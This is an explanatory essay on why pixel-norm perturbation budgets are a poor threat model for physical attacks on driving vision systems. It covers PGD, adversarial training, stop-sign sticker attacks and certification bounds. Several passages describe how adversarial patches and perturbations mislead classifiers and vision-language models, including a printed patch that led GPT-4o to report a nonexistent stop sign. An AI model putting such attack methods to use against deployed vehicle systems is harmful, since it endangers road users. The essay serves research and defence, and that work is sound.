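# Why pixel-norm perturbation budgets fail as threat models for physical-world attacks

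## What a pixel-norm budget is and why researchers adopted it

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known examples are photographs with a faint pattern of changes added. A model that labeled the original photograph correctly mislabels the altered one, although a person may see no difference between them. Automated vehicles use models of this kind to find lanes, signs and pedestrians in camera images, so the weakness matters for road safety.

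To study adversarial attacks, researchers need a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Much of the work on images reduces what the attacker can do to a single number. The attacker may alter the stored image in any way, provided that the size of the alteration, computed from the pixel values, stays within a fixed limit. This limit is the pixel-norm budget, usually written ε (epsilon). Researchers disagree about whether it is very relevant to a physical attacker, such as someone standing beside a road, and the disagreement depends largely on how the budget works.

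### Measuring a change to an image

A digital camera divides the scene into a grid of pixels and records the strengths of red, green and blue in each one. Ordinary image files store each strength as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is then a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

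Call the original list x and the altered list x′. The difference, δ = x′ − x, is another list of 3,072 numbers, and a pixel norm condenses it into one figure. Three norms are common:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all, however much they differ.

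Choosing a norm means choosing which changes count as small. Shifting every value in the small image by 8/255, or eight steps on the camera's 0-to-255 scale, produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 8/255 (about 0.031), an L2 norm of √(3,072 × (8/255)²) (about 1.74), and an L0 norm of 1,024, since every pixel has changed. Turning a single black pixel white instead produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible value, an L2 norm of √3 (about 1.73), and an L0 norm of 1. The first change looks like a faint haze over the whole picture and the second like one glaring dot, yet they are almost the same size in L2. In L-infinity the dot is about 32 times larger, and in L0 the haze is 1,024 times larger.

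The L2 norm also depends on image size. The same shift of 8/255 in a driving photograph of 1,600 by 900 pixels, which holds 4.32 million values, gives an L2 norm of about 65. An L2 budget therefore means little without the image size, whereas an L-infinity budget applies unchanged to images of any size. That may be part of why driving papers mostly state their budgets in L-infinity.

The norm ball is the set of all images within the budget of a given image. For L-infinity it is shaped like a box, because each value can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others. The ball contains too many images to test one by one. At 8/255, each value that is not near the ends of the scale has 17 possible levels, so the ball around one 32 by 32 color image can contain up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

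### Searching the ball, and training against the search

The standard attack problem is a search for the worst image in the ball. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, puts it in essentially this form:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Researchers run the search on every image in a test set. The robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly, and papers report it next to the clean accuracy on unaltered images. A poor search misses altered images that the model would mislabel, which makes the robust accuracy too high.

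The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, resets any value more than ε from the original to that limit, and repeats. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) gives the update for road signs as x_{t+1} = Proj_ε(x_t + α · sign(∇L)), where Proj_ε resets the values that exceed the limit. In *Off the Rails*, an attack on driving software, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) use ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 steps. With those settings, a value that keeps moving the same way reaches its limit after four steps, and the attacker uses the other sixteen to search for the most damaging combination of limits. PGD requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can run it on a different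 model and hope that the result transfers.

Adversarial training turns the same search into a defence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the model's weights to minimise that loss on average. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD against the current model, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels. Some trainers mix in clean images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, weights clean and attacked losses equally, uses a 20-step attack, and trains separate models for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The budget therefore affects what the model learns as well as how it is tested. The inner search covers only the chosen ball, so *Improving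 Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) overstates the method's reach when it credits it with models "robust to any class of attacks". Later methods that replace the search with a proof, such as randomized smoothing, are also limited to the chosen ball.

### Where the budget came from

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that started this line of research, did not set a budget. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, measured in L2, that would make a network give a label of their choosing, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The size of the change was therefore a result of the experiment, and it was surprisingly small. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the altered images looked the same as the originals to the human eye. The same perturbation could also mislead a second network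 trained on different images.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fixed the size of the change in advance and asked how much harm it could do. Their argument for a limit began with the camera's precision. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the scale, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every pixel value moves by less than that. This gives an L-infinity limit that does not depend on what an attacker can do.

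Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the average size of a weight is m, shifting every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the total by εmn. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the total changes by about 96 times the average weight size, although no value moves by more than eight steps out of 255. The same L-infinity norm therefore allows a larger change in the output as the number of pixels grows. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, and they used this idea to build a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. PGD is the repeated form of that attack.

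On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the one-step attack at ε = 0.25 made one network misread 89.4% of the altered images. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. These results are a good argument for studying worst cases, because they show that two changes of equal norm can have very different effects.

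But 0.25 is about 64 steps on the 255-step scale, far more than any sensor discards. A footnote justifies this larger budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. The same paper therefore bases one limit on what the camera discards and another on what a person can still read.

The budget was so useful mainly for the second reason. An attack produces new images, and each needs a correct label before a model's answer can be scored. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to a procedure in which a model asks a person to label new images, except that a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the person. Scoring relies on the same step. If every image in the ball around a photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, a computer can mark the model's answer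 to any of them without anyone looking. A test set of 10,000 photographs yields 10,000 new images for each combination of attack, budget and model, and labelling them all by hand would make routine comparison impractical.

The case for norm budgets is strong on these terms. Madry and colleagues argued that a robustness guarantee must start from a precise definition of the attacks it covers, and a norm ball provides one. Laboratories that report robust accuracy at 8/255 on the same test set have worked on the same problem, so others can try to improve on their results. PGD is easy to implement because one line of code clips each value back into the allowed range. When a model fails on an image that looks identical to one it got right, the failure can't be blamed on an ambiguous picture. Vaguer rules, such as "any image a person would still recognise", lose most of these advantages.

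### Unnoticed changes and limited attackers

An altered image keeps its original label as long as it still shows the same thing. A stop sign with an obvious scratch across it is still a stop sign. Researchers went on to use the pixel-norm budget for more than preserving labels, in two ways that often appear together.

Researchers treated the budget both as a stand-in for "people will not notice" and as a limit on what the attacker can do. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) take the first view in *UniAda*, an attack on software that steers directly from camera images. They explain that they limit the changes so that the original and altered frames look the same to human eyes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observed that many papers take the need for stealth for granted, and so turn a rough measure of perception into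 a constraint on the attacker. They argued that the resulting rules matched no specific security concern.

Either of these claims can hold without the other. Someone who has broken into a car's camera feed can write any pixel values they like, and would keep to 8/255 only to stay hidden. Someone with a pot of paint can turn a few pixels of the camera's image from white to black, but cannot adjust every pixel by a chosen amount.

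In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi and colleagues describe ε as controlling the "imperceptibility budget" of an attacker who intercepts the camera feed and modifies it before it reaches the driving system. They also study a second attacker, who attaches a printed patch to a nearby object such as a vehicle. ε does not limit the patch, which may contain any colours and, in their simulation, covers half of the box that marks out the target vehicle.

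### Budgets in current driving research

Researchers still regularly use pixel budgets for attacks on driving systems. *Off the Rails* describes a digital attack on planners, the software that picks a vehicle's path. The attack alters only the front camera's images, with a budget of 8/255. On a planning benchmark, it raised collision rates to between 25.8% and 50.7% for the four planners Bouzidi and colleagues tested.

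Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attack models that describe driving video in words. They aim for "unnoticeable" perturbations and try budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, fixing the budget at 16/255 in one test. On dashboard-camera footage, their full attack succeeded 71% of the time against one general-purpose model and 84.2% against another, where success means that the wording of the model's answer changed enough. Zhang and colleagues, whose manuscript appears to date from about 2023, use much smaller budgets of 2/255 for simulated video and 5/255 for real video. They say they chose these values to balance the harm done against how similar the frames look.

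These budgets span a factor of sixteen, from 2/255 to 32/255, in papers that all aim at changes a person would miss. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a study of attacks on training data, used 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and found the changes slightly visible at 16/255. Visibility presumably depends on the picture and the pattern as well as on ε, so ε alone cannot establish whether a person would notice a change, and this result does not show that 16/255 is visible in dashboard video.

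Some researchers limit changes to something other than pixel values. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, cap changes to the internal variables of an image generator at 0.03. This looks like a pixel budget of about 8/255, but it doesn't directly limit the pixels. The researchers check afterwards, with standard similarity scores, how far the generated frames differ from the originals.

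Pixel-norm budgets suit physical attacks least, and papers handle these attacks differently. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a defence for driving models, gives "global" attacks a norm budget but defines "local" attacks as visible, high-intensity patches with no budget. It uses the phrase "physical-world threat" for the patches. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) keeps a budget for the sake of stealth, even though its patch is intended for printing. The patch covers 120 by 120 pixels, 1% of a 1,600 by 900 frame, and each pixel value may differ from the original image by at most 16/255. In 40.3% of scenes in the main test, the patch led GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, to report a stop sign that was not there.

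The 16/255 limit applies to the difference between the patch and one stored frame. Once someone prints the patch, the camera records new values for it and its surroundings when the car moves or the sun goes behind a cloud, so the limit no longer restricts how much the patch stands out.

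## Stickers on a stop sign, measured in pixel norms

The best-known physical attack on a road sign consists of a few black and white stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether someone could alter a real sign so that a classifier would misread it from many distances and angles, not just in one stored photograph. Signs were a demanding test because they are so plain that alterations are hard to hide, and because a moving camera keeps recording them from new positions. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from two small classifiers that the researchers built themselves and don't show how cars now on sale would perform.

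### The attacker and the mask

In this threat model, the attacker can change objects in the street but cannot control the vehicle's systems. The attacker knows the classifier completely, including its weights. Eykholt and colleagues gave two reasons for assuming this: an attacker might reconstruct a close copy of the model from a vehicle, and defenders need to know what the strongest attacker could do. The attacker also chooses in advance which wrong label the model should give. If the aim is Speed Limit 45 and the model reads the stop sign as a yield sign, the attempt counts as a failure.

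The threat model describes things that a person at a roadside could do, though it is fair to doubt that many such attackers exist. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) remarked in a footnote to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues objected that anyone who can reach a sign can also knock it over.

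A mask marks where changes may appear and confines them to the face of the sign. The attacker cannot repaint the trees and sky behind it, and that background changes with every view. The mask also shapes the stickers like graffiti or abstract art. Eykholt and colleagues wanted people to see the alteration and dismiss it as vandalism, so that it would "hide in the human psyche".

Eykholt et al. also pointed out that a physical change can be too faint for the camera to record, in which case it has no effect. The attacker therefore has to make the change at least large enough to be recorded, but a pixel-norm budget only sets a maximum. Their method did include a norm, as a penalty that favoured smaller changes, but it didn't cap their size.

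### The tests of 2017

The first classifier recognised 17 common American signs, with 91% accuracy on its test set. The researchers trained the second on a German collection, after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and it reached 95.7%. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A misclassification counted only if the model classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position.

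With stickers in the style of abstract art, the first classifier reported Speed Limit 45 from all 15 positions. With stickers shaped like graffiti lettering, it did so from 10 (66.67%). The second classifier reported Speed Limit 80 from 12 (80%). All eight failed attacks were within 15 feet of the sign, where the stickers look largest. Angle may explain this better than distance, since the researchers tried the steepest angles only close up, though one of the failures was head-on at five feet. The first classifier also misread a full-size printed poster of a stop sign, with fainter changes across its face, from every position.

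For the drive-by test, the researchers filmed the sign from a smartphone fixed to a car as it approached on a straight road from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. The art stickers produced the chosen wrong answer in 84.8% of these frames for the first classifier and 87.5% for the second. The poster produced it in 100% of frames for the first classifier.

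In these tests, someone cropped each image by hand, so the classifier always received a neater picture of the sign than it would on a real road. With a looser, partly random crop, the art stickers' success rate fell to about 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although the classifiers still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time. A car also needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in the frame. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues showed that these stickers did not fool leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did work on detectors. The experiment is good evidence that a visible, ordinary-looking alteration can mislead a classifier across many views, but much weaker evidence about what a whole car would do.

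### The norm of a sticker

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, used a simple digital stand-in for such stickers, a 7-by-7-pixel square on a 32-by-32-pixel image of a sign. The square covers 49 of 1,024 pixels, or 4.8%, and contains 147 colour values. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that it changes each of those values by 0.5, half of the full range. A black sticker on a stop sign's white lettering could change all three of a pixel's colour values by nearly 1, while on the red background it would mostly change the red value.

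The L-infinity norm of this change is 0.5, which is 16 times a budget of 8/255. The L2 norm is 0.5 × √147, or about 6.1, which is 12 times 0.5, a common budget for images of this size.

The same sticker has different norms in a sharper image. At 224 by 224 pixels, another common input size, everything is seven times wider:

| | 32 by 32 image | 224 by 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker, in pixels | 7 by 7 | 49 by 49 |
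| Share of the image | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| L-infinity norm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 norm | 6.1 | 42.4 |
| L0 norm | 49 | 2,401 |

A sticker's pixel norms also change as a car approaches. The width of a sign in the camera frame is roughly inversely proportional to its distance, so the sticker becomes eight times wider between 40 feet and 5 feet. Its L2 norm grows about eightfold and its L0 norm about 64-fold, although the physical sticker hasn't changed. Its L-infinity norm varies less. A distant sticker may cover only part of a pixel, in which case the camera blends it with its surroundings, and in dim light the recorded difference between black and white shrinks unless the camera compensates.

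For neatly cropped signs, the L2 measurement can be kept roughly constant. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of values in the image gives an average change per value, which for this sticker is 0.109 at both resolutions. Many sign classifiers, including the two in the experiment, also resize every crop to a fixed size, so the norm at the model's input stays roughly constant during the approach. Neither method helps with driving software that takes in the whole frame. In a frame of 1,600 by 900 pixels, the average change rises from about 0.003 when the sticker is 7 pixels wide to 0.020 when it is 49 pixels wide. Even for a cropped sign, the unadjusted L2 norm depends on the input size an engineer chose, which is unrelated to what a vandal can carry to the roadside.

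### Why a larger budget does not help

Enlarging the L-infinity ball enough to include the sticker makes it impossible for a classifier to be both constant and correct within the ball around every sign. The radius would have to be at least 0.5. Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a uniform grey image with every value at 0.5 would then be in the ball around every photograph. A classifier that gives a single answer throughout the ball around a stop sign, and a single answer throughout the ball around a speed-limit sign, must therefore give both signs the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

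At an L-infinity distortion of 0.5, no model can do better than random guessing, which means an accuracy of about 6% with 17 equally common signs. Carlini and colleagues recommended using this fact to check research papers. They also noted that noise of 0.2 already makes most pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, completely unrecognisable, although people can often still read handwritten digits at 0.3.

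Researchers sometimes miss this limit. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) examined a defence whose developers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at an L-infinity distortion of 2.0, twice the pixel range. An attacker with that budget can replace any picture with any other, so the low success rate could only mean that the original tests used weak attacks. A better attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at a distortion of 0.25.

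The argument also applies in L2 if two signs are similar enough. Suppose two speed-limit signs, photographed in the same place and light, differ only in the strokes of one digit, which change each colour value by 0.8 in 3% of the pixels. In a 32 by 32 image that is about 31 pixels, or 93 values, so the two images are 0.8 × √93 ≈ 7.7 apart. The image halfway between them is less than 3.9 from each. L2 balls of radius 6.1 around the two images, just large enough to include the sticker, therefore overlap heavily, and no classifier can give the right answer throughout both. Replacing one speed limit with another can be only a slightly larger change in L2 than putting a sticker on the sign.

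The same geometry provides the best argument for small budgets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust within radius r. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An attacker who moves a picture of a cat by less than r leaves it less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same.

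Yang and colleagues then measured the gaps in four real image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in L-infinity, so budgets of up to about 27/255 are possible in principle, compared with the usual 8/255 (0.031). In a collection of photographed house numbers, perhaps the nearest of the four to road signs, the smallest gap was 0.094 after three faulty images were excluded, which allows about 12/255. A radius of 0.5 would require every pair of images from different classes to differ somewhere by the full range from 0 to 1, but the largest of the four minimum gaps was 0.737, for handwritten digits. Most images are further from their neighbours than these worst pairs, so a budget slightly above the limit might reduce accuracy only a little, but at 0.5 every pair of balls overlaps.

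Adversarial training can fail at much smaller budgets. When Wu and colleagues trained sign classifiers with a budget of 32/255, a quarter of the sticker's 0.5, the models misread more than 90% of unaltered test signs. Part of the problem may lie in the training procedure rather than in a geometric limit, because a face-recognition model that they trained in stages up to the same budget still identified 80.85% of unaltered faces, down from 98.94% without adversarial training. Even when training works, the results of using a larger budget can be misleading. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) found that raising an already high L-infinity training budget kept improving models' scores against L-infinity attacks but lowered their scores against a more varied set of attacks.

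Carlini and colleagues accepted that norm budgets are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well. They defended them as a minimum standard because a model that is not robust in a small norm ball will almost certainly not be robust to realistic attacks, even though passing the small-ball test does not guarantee that robustness. Stickers make this claim hard to sustain in general. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, built a classifier with provable protection against small patches, and it did somewhat worse than an undefended model under a small L-infinity attack. Resistance to patches evidently does not require resistance to faint changes across the whole image. Carlini and colleagues' claim may still hold for an attacker who can use both.

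### Counting pixels instead

Another reply is that the critics have picked the wrong norm. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so in L0 it is small: 49 pixels out of 1,024. This is a serious proposal. An L0 limit can describe a real attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues, who were generally critical of norm budgets, cited earlier work on spam detection that gave a realistic justification for one. Levine and Feizi observed that a patch of m by m pixels is simply an L0 attack on m² pixels, so a proof covering every change to 49 pixels would cover our sticker wherever it was placed. (Papers differ on whether to count pixels or colour values, which would make it 147.)

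Such a proof must also cover a vast number of changes that no sticker could produce. A 7 by 7 square fits into a 32 by 32 image in 676 positions, but there are about 10 to the power of 84 ways to choose 49 pixels, and nearly all of them are scattered dots.

Scattered dots are also more effective than a patch. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) attacked two standard classifiers of 224 by 224 images without using their weights. Changing 50 scattered pixels, 0.1% of the image, raised the error rates to 98.2% and 95.8%. A square patch of 400 pixels succeeded 87.8% and 79.5% of the time. The two measures differ slightly because the error rates include images that the models already misread, but the patch attack did worse despite changing eight times as many pixels. A patch attack that used the weights did better, succeeding 98.3% and 82.2% of the time.

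A defender who ignores contiguity, the fact that a sticker's pixels are all adjacent, pays heavily for it. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtained L0 guarantees by deleting all but k randomly chosen pixels, classifying what was left, and taking a majority vote over many repetitions. An attacked pixel can affect a vote only if it is among the k that remain. When the attacker controls ρ of the image's d pixels, the probability of this is

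Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The proof needs the winning label to have more than 0.5 + Δ of the vote, so Δ must be below 0.5. For 49 attacked pixels out of 1,024, that allows k to be at most 14, and the model would have to recognise a road sign from 14 scattered pixels. If the defender may assume that the attacked pixels form a square, it is possible to keep one solid block instead. The same limit on Δ then permits a block of 16 by 16, or 256 pixels.

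Levine and Feizi's 2019 guarantees were therefore small. For the median image, they held for up to 8 changed pixels on handwritten digits and 16 on ImageNet, whereas the sticker covers 2,401 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) improved on the method for most numbers of changed pixels, but the improvement was on small grayscale images of digits and clothing.

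L0 also doesn't account for placement. It counts 49 pixels of sky the same as 49 pixels of lettering, although the attacker can reach only the sign, and Eykholt and colleagues found that the stickers' position on it affected how well they worked. L0 also allows the attacker to use any colour, while a printer can produce only some colours and reproduces those imperfectly, so the researchers had to allow for printing errors. Finally, a norm ball of any kind lets the attacker choose a new change for each image, whereas someone using stickers has to choose once, and the result must work in every frame as the vehicle approaches the sign.

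Wu and colleagues' rectangle keeps the changed pixels contiguous, but they deliberately ignored printability and viewpoint. This simplification is sensible for a defence, because a model that withstands an unrealistically strong attacker will also withstand a weaker one. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) tries to add shape to the norm itself by limiting the number of pixel groups that change as well as the number of single pixels. Unlike earlier methods for structured changes, it can describe several separate patches, like the set of stickers used in the 2017 attack.

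Even an L0 budget that also limited the shape of the changed region would not cover the other attack in the same paper, a printed poster. The poster could change pixels anywhere on the face of the sign, each only slightly, so its L0 norm could be many times that of the stickers, although the attacker puts up only one sheet of paper.

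## The 2018 critique of the rules of adversarial-example research

Stickers and posters do not fit neatly into any norm ball, and one response is to look for a better measure. In a 2018 paper, Gilmer and colleagues instead asked what someone attacking a real system would want and be able to do, and whether the usual pixel-norm rules describe such a person. They found these rules in well over fifty recent papers on defences, and concluded that most of this work studied "abstract, toy games". Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped to introduce the fixed budget in 2014, and he gives a separate view in two places in the paper.

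The criticism applies only to papers that claim to make systems more secure. Gilmer and colleagues exempted older research on spam and malware, which had developed in response to real attackers, and studies that examined small perturbations for reasons other than security.

### The questions a game must answer

Gilmer and colleagues described an attack on a model as a game between an attacker and a defender, and a threat model as the rules of that game. The rules should state the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a model to read a stop sign as Speed Limit 45 has a harder task than someone who will accept any wrong answer. If the attacker could reach their goal without causing a labelling error, the game probably leaves out something important about the system's security.

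The rules must also state what the attacker knows. At one extreme, the attacker has the model's weights and training data. At the other, they can only submit inputs and see the answers, perhaps a limited number of times.

The action space is the set of inputs that the attacker may submit. It depends on where the attacker's starting image comes from, which papers often leave unstated. Under the usual pixel-norm rules, the attacker receives a random image from the test set and has to make the model misclassify it. Real attackers can often pick a more convenient starting point or do without one. A spammer, for example, writes a new message and has no reason to adjust a random old one.

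Who moves first and whether the game repeats also matter. When the attacker moves first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. In most papers on norm budgets, the defender moves first and has to withstand every attack devised later. In spam filtering, both sides move repeatedly. A car maker that sends out software updates is in a similar position, although it moves more slowly and its mistakes can be more serious.

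### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five action spaces, from the most restricted attacker to the least, and looked for a realistic example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that a person cannot detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
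| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a person | Passing a face-recognition camera and a guard in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, the people watching are on the attacker's side. They will accept a cropped picture, or a film of someone's television screen, as long as they can follow the fight, and pirates do use such tricks. The guard in the face-recognition example doesn't know the faces of the people on the banned list and only checks that each visitor's face is visible and that nothing looks odd. The guard has no original face to compare with the disguise, so the size of the change is irrelevant. Malware only has to run and do its damage, so how it looks to a person doesn't matter.

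A pixel-norm budget fits the indistinguishable perturbation best, though still poorly. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most pictures it is a large change in any pixel norm.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service whose attackers needed their changes to be indistinguishable from the original. Subtlety often helps by making an attack easier to deny and slower to discover, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try a more obvious one or start from a different image. The scenarios that other papers had offered as motivation were also weak. If someone altered a cheque so that a machine read a larger amount, a bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery might work better. At a guarded checkpoint, patterned glasses fool only the camera, while a good prosthetic disguise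 also fools the guard.

This was an informal search, and Gilmer and colleagues described their examples as sketches. The attacker in *Off the Rails*, who intercepts a car's camera feed and changes it slightly, may be the best candidate from driving research. But it isn't clear who would be looking at the feed, and someone with that much access could probably do damage more directly. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) made the same objection to a well-known medical scenario, arguing that anyone able to alter a patient's scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record.

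### The stop sign

Road signs were perhaps the most common motivating example in papers on defences. Typically, an attacker makes tiny changes to a sign so that self-driving cars misread it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues asked why the changes would have to be tiny, since someone at an intersection can freely deface the sign or alter its surroundings. Even the conspicuous stickers of 2017 took a lot of effort and expertise. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it, or knock it over, none of which requires any knowledge of machine learning. Knocking the sign over also works in any light and from any angle, which is hard to achieve with an adversarial sticker.

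Gilmer and colleagues also argued that a car's control system has to handle sign problems safely even when no attacker is involved. Signs blow down in the wind, some intersections lack a sign they should have, pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. If the control system handles these cases safely, an adversarial sign should also do less harm. They therefore doubted the value of a classifier that resists faint perturbations but misreads more unaltered signs.

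I find this second argument less complete than the first.

A car whose map shows a stop sign may cope when it detects none. But if it confidently detects a Speed Limit 45 sign where a real sign belongs, that reading is presumably harder to dismiss than a sign printed on a T-shirt.

### When an easier attack exists

An attacker who could knock a sign over might still put stickers on it. An easier attack makes a harder one pointless only if it achieves the same result at no greater risk to the attacker.

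A bag over a stop sign is plainly sabotage, whereas stickers can pass for ordinary vandalism. Stickers may also last longer, because drivers need the sign and are likely to report one that has fallen, but have less reason to report one they can still read. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, considered the objection that attackers must make imperceptible changes to traffic signs because someone would notice and report anything else. He rejected it because nobody can watch every input, which also suggests that visible stickers could stay up for some time.

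Stickers are also more selective than removing the sign. A missing stop sign endangers everyone at the intersection, while an adversarial one mainly affects cars that run a particular model, which might suit an attacker who wants to discredit one manufacturer. Scale is a weaker argument for stickers, because an attacker can print any number of copies of a working design but someone still has to go to each sign and attach them.

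For most purposes, then, an attacker would do better to knock the sign over than to put stickers on it, though stickers could still be useful in some cases. That possibility does little to justify pixel-norm budgets. A deniable, long-lasting alteration must be one that people ignore, and graffiti can meet that condition while changing pixels far more than any usual ε allows.

The ranking can also change over time. Raff and colleagues treated an easier alternative as one sign that a published attack was unrealistic, but they expected adversarial examples to eventually become the easiest route if companies improved only their ordinary security. They considered robust models most useful where attackers have already stolen data or where a company gives its model to customers who can take it apart. Car makers arguably give customers that access with every car they sell.

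### What real attackers do

Evidence about real attackers mostly supports this ranking. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

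Neither search could rule out more sophisticated attacks. The database would not include an attack that nobody noticed, and the uncertain cases would not include a page that the detector misclassified with confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited their work for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

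Apruzzese and colleagues also criticised how researchers measure the resources an attacker needs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Most attack papers counted queries to the model. In a contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. However, the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

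*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reached a milder conclusion from a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that all six of the most studied kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, were relevant to some systems in use, but that researchers often assumed attackers had more access than those systems allowed, including far more queries. This criticism concerns what the attacker knows and can try, so a paper could answer it fully and still use an unrealistic action space.

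### A licence-plate attack with legal limits

Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers to start from a real system and, ideally, from an attack that someone has carried out. They praised a study whose authors had noticed spammers misspelling telltale words and had built a filter that handled the misspellings.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, took a similar approach to cameras that read licence plates. They limit the attacker by circumstances rather than by a pixel-norm budget. The attacker can't touch the plate reader's software or hardware during the attack, has little money or technical knowledge, needs something that works outdoors at various distances and angles, and must stay within Texas law.

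Gilmer and colleagues considered licence plates in 2018 and found the scenario weak. People can review the photographs behind a traffic fine, so a misread plate would only attract their attention, and simpler ways of hiding the plate would defeat human reviewers as well. Requiring the attack to be legal changes the comparison with these simpler methods, because obscuring a plate is illegal and gives the police a reason to stop the car. Kalidasu and Ganapathy prioritised legality because the police may struggle to deal with an attack that clearly breaks no law.

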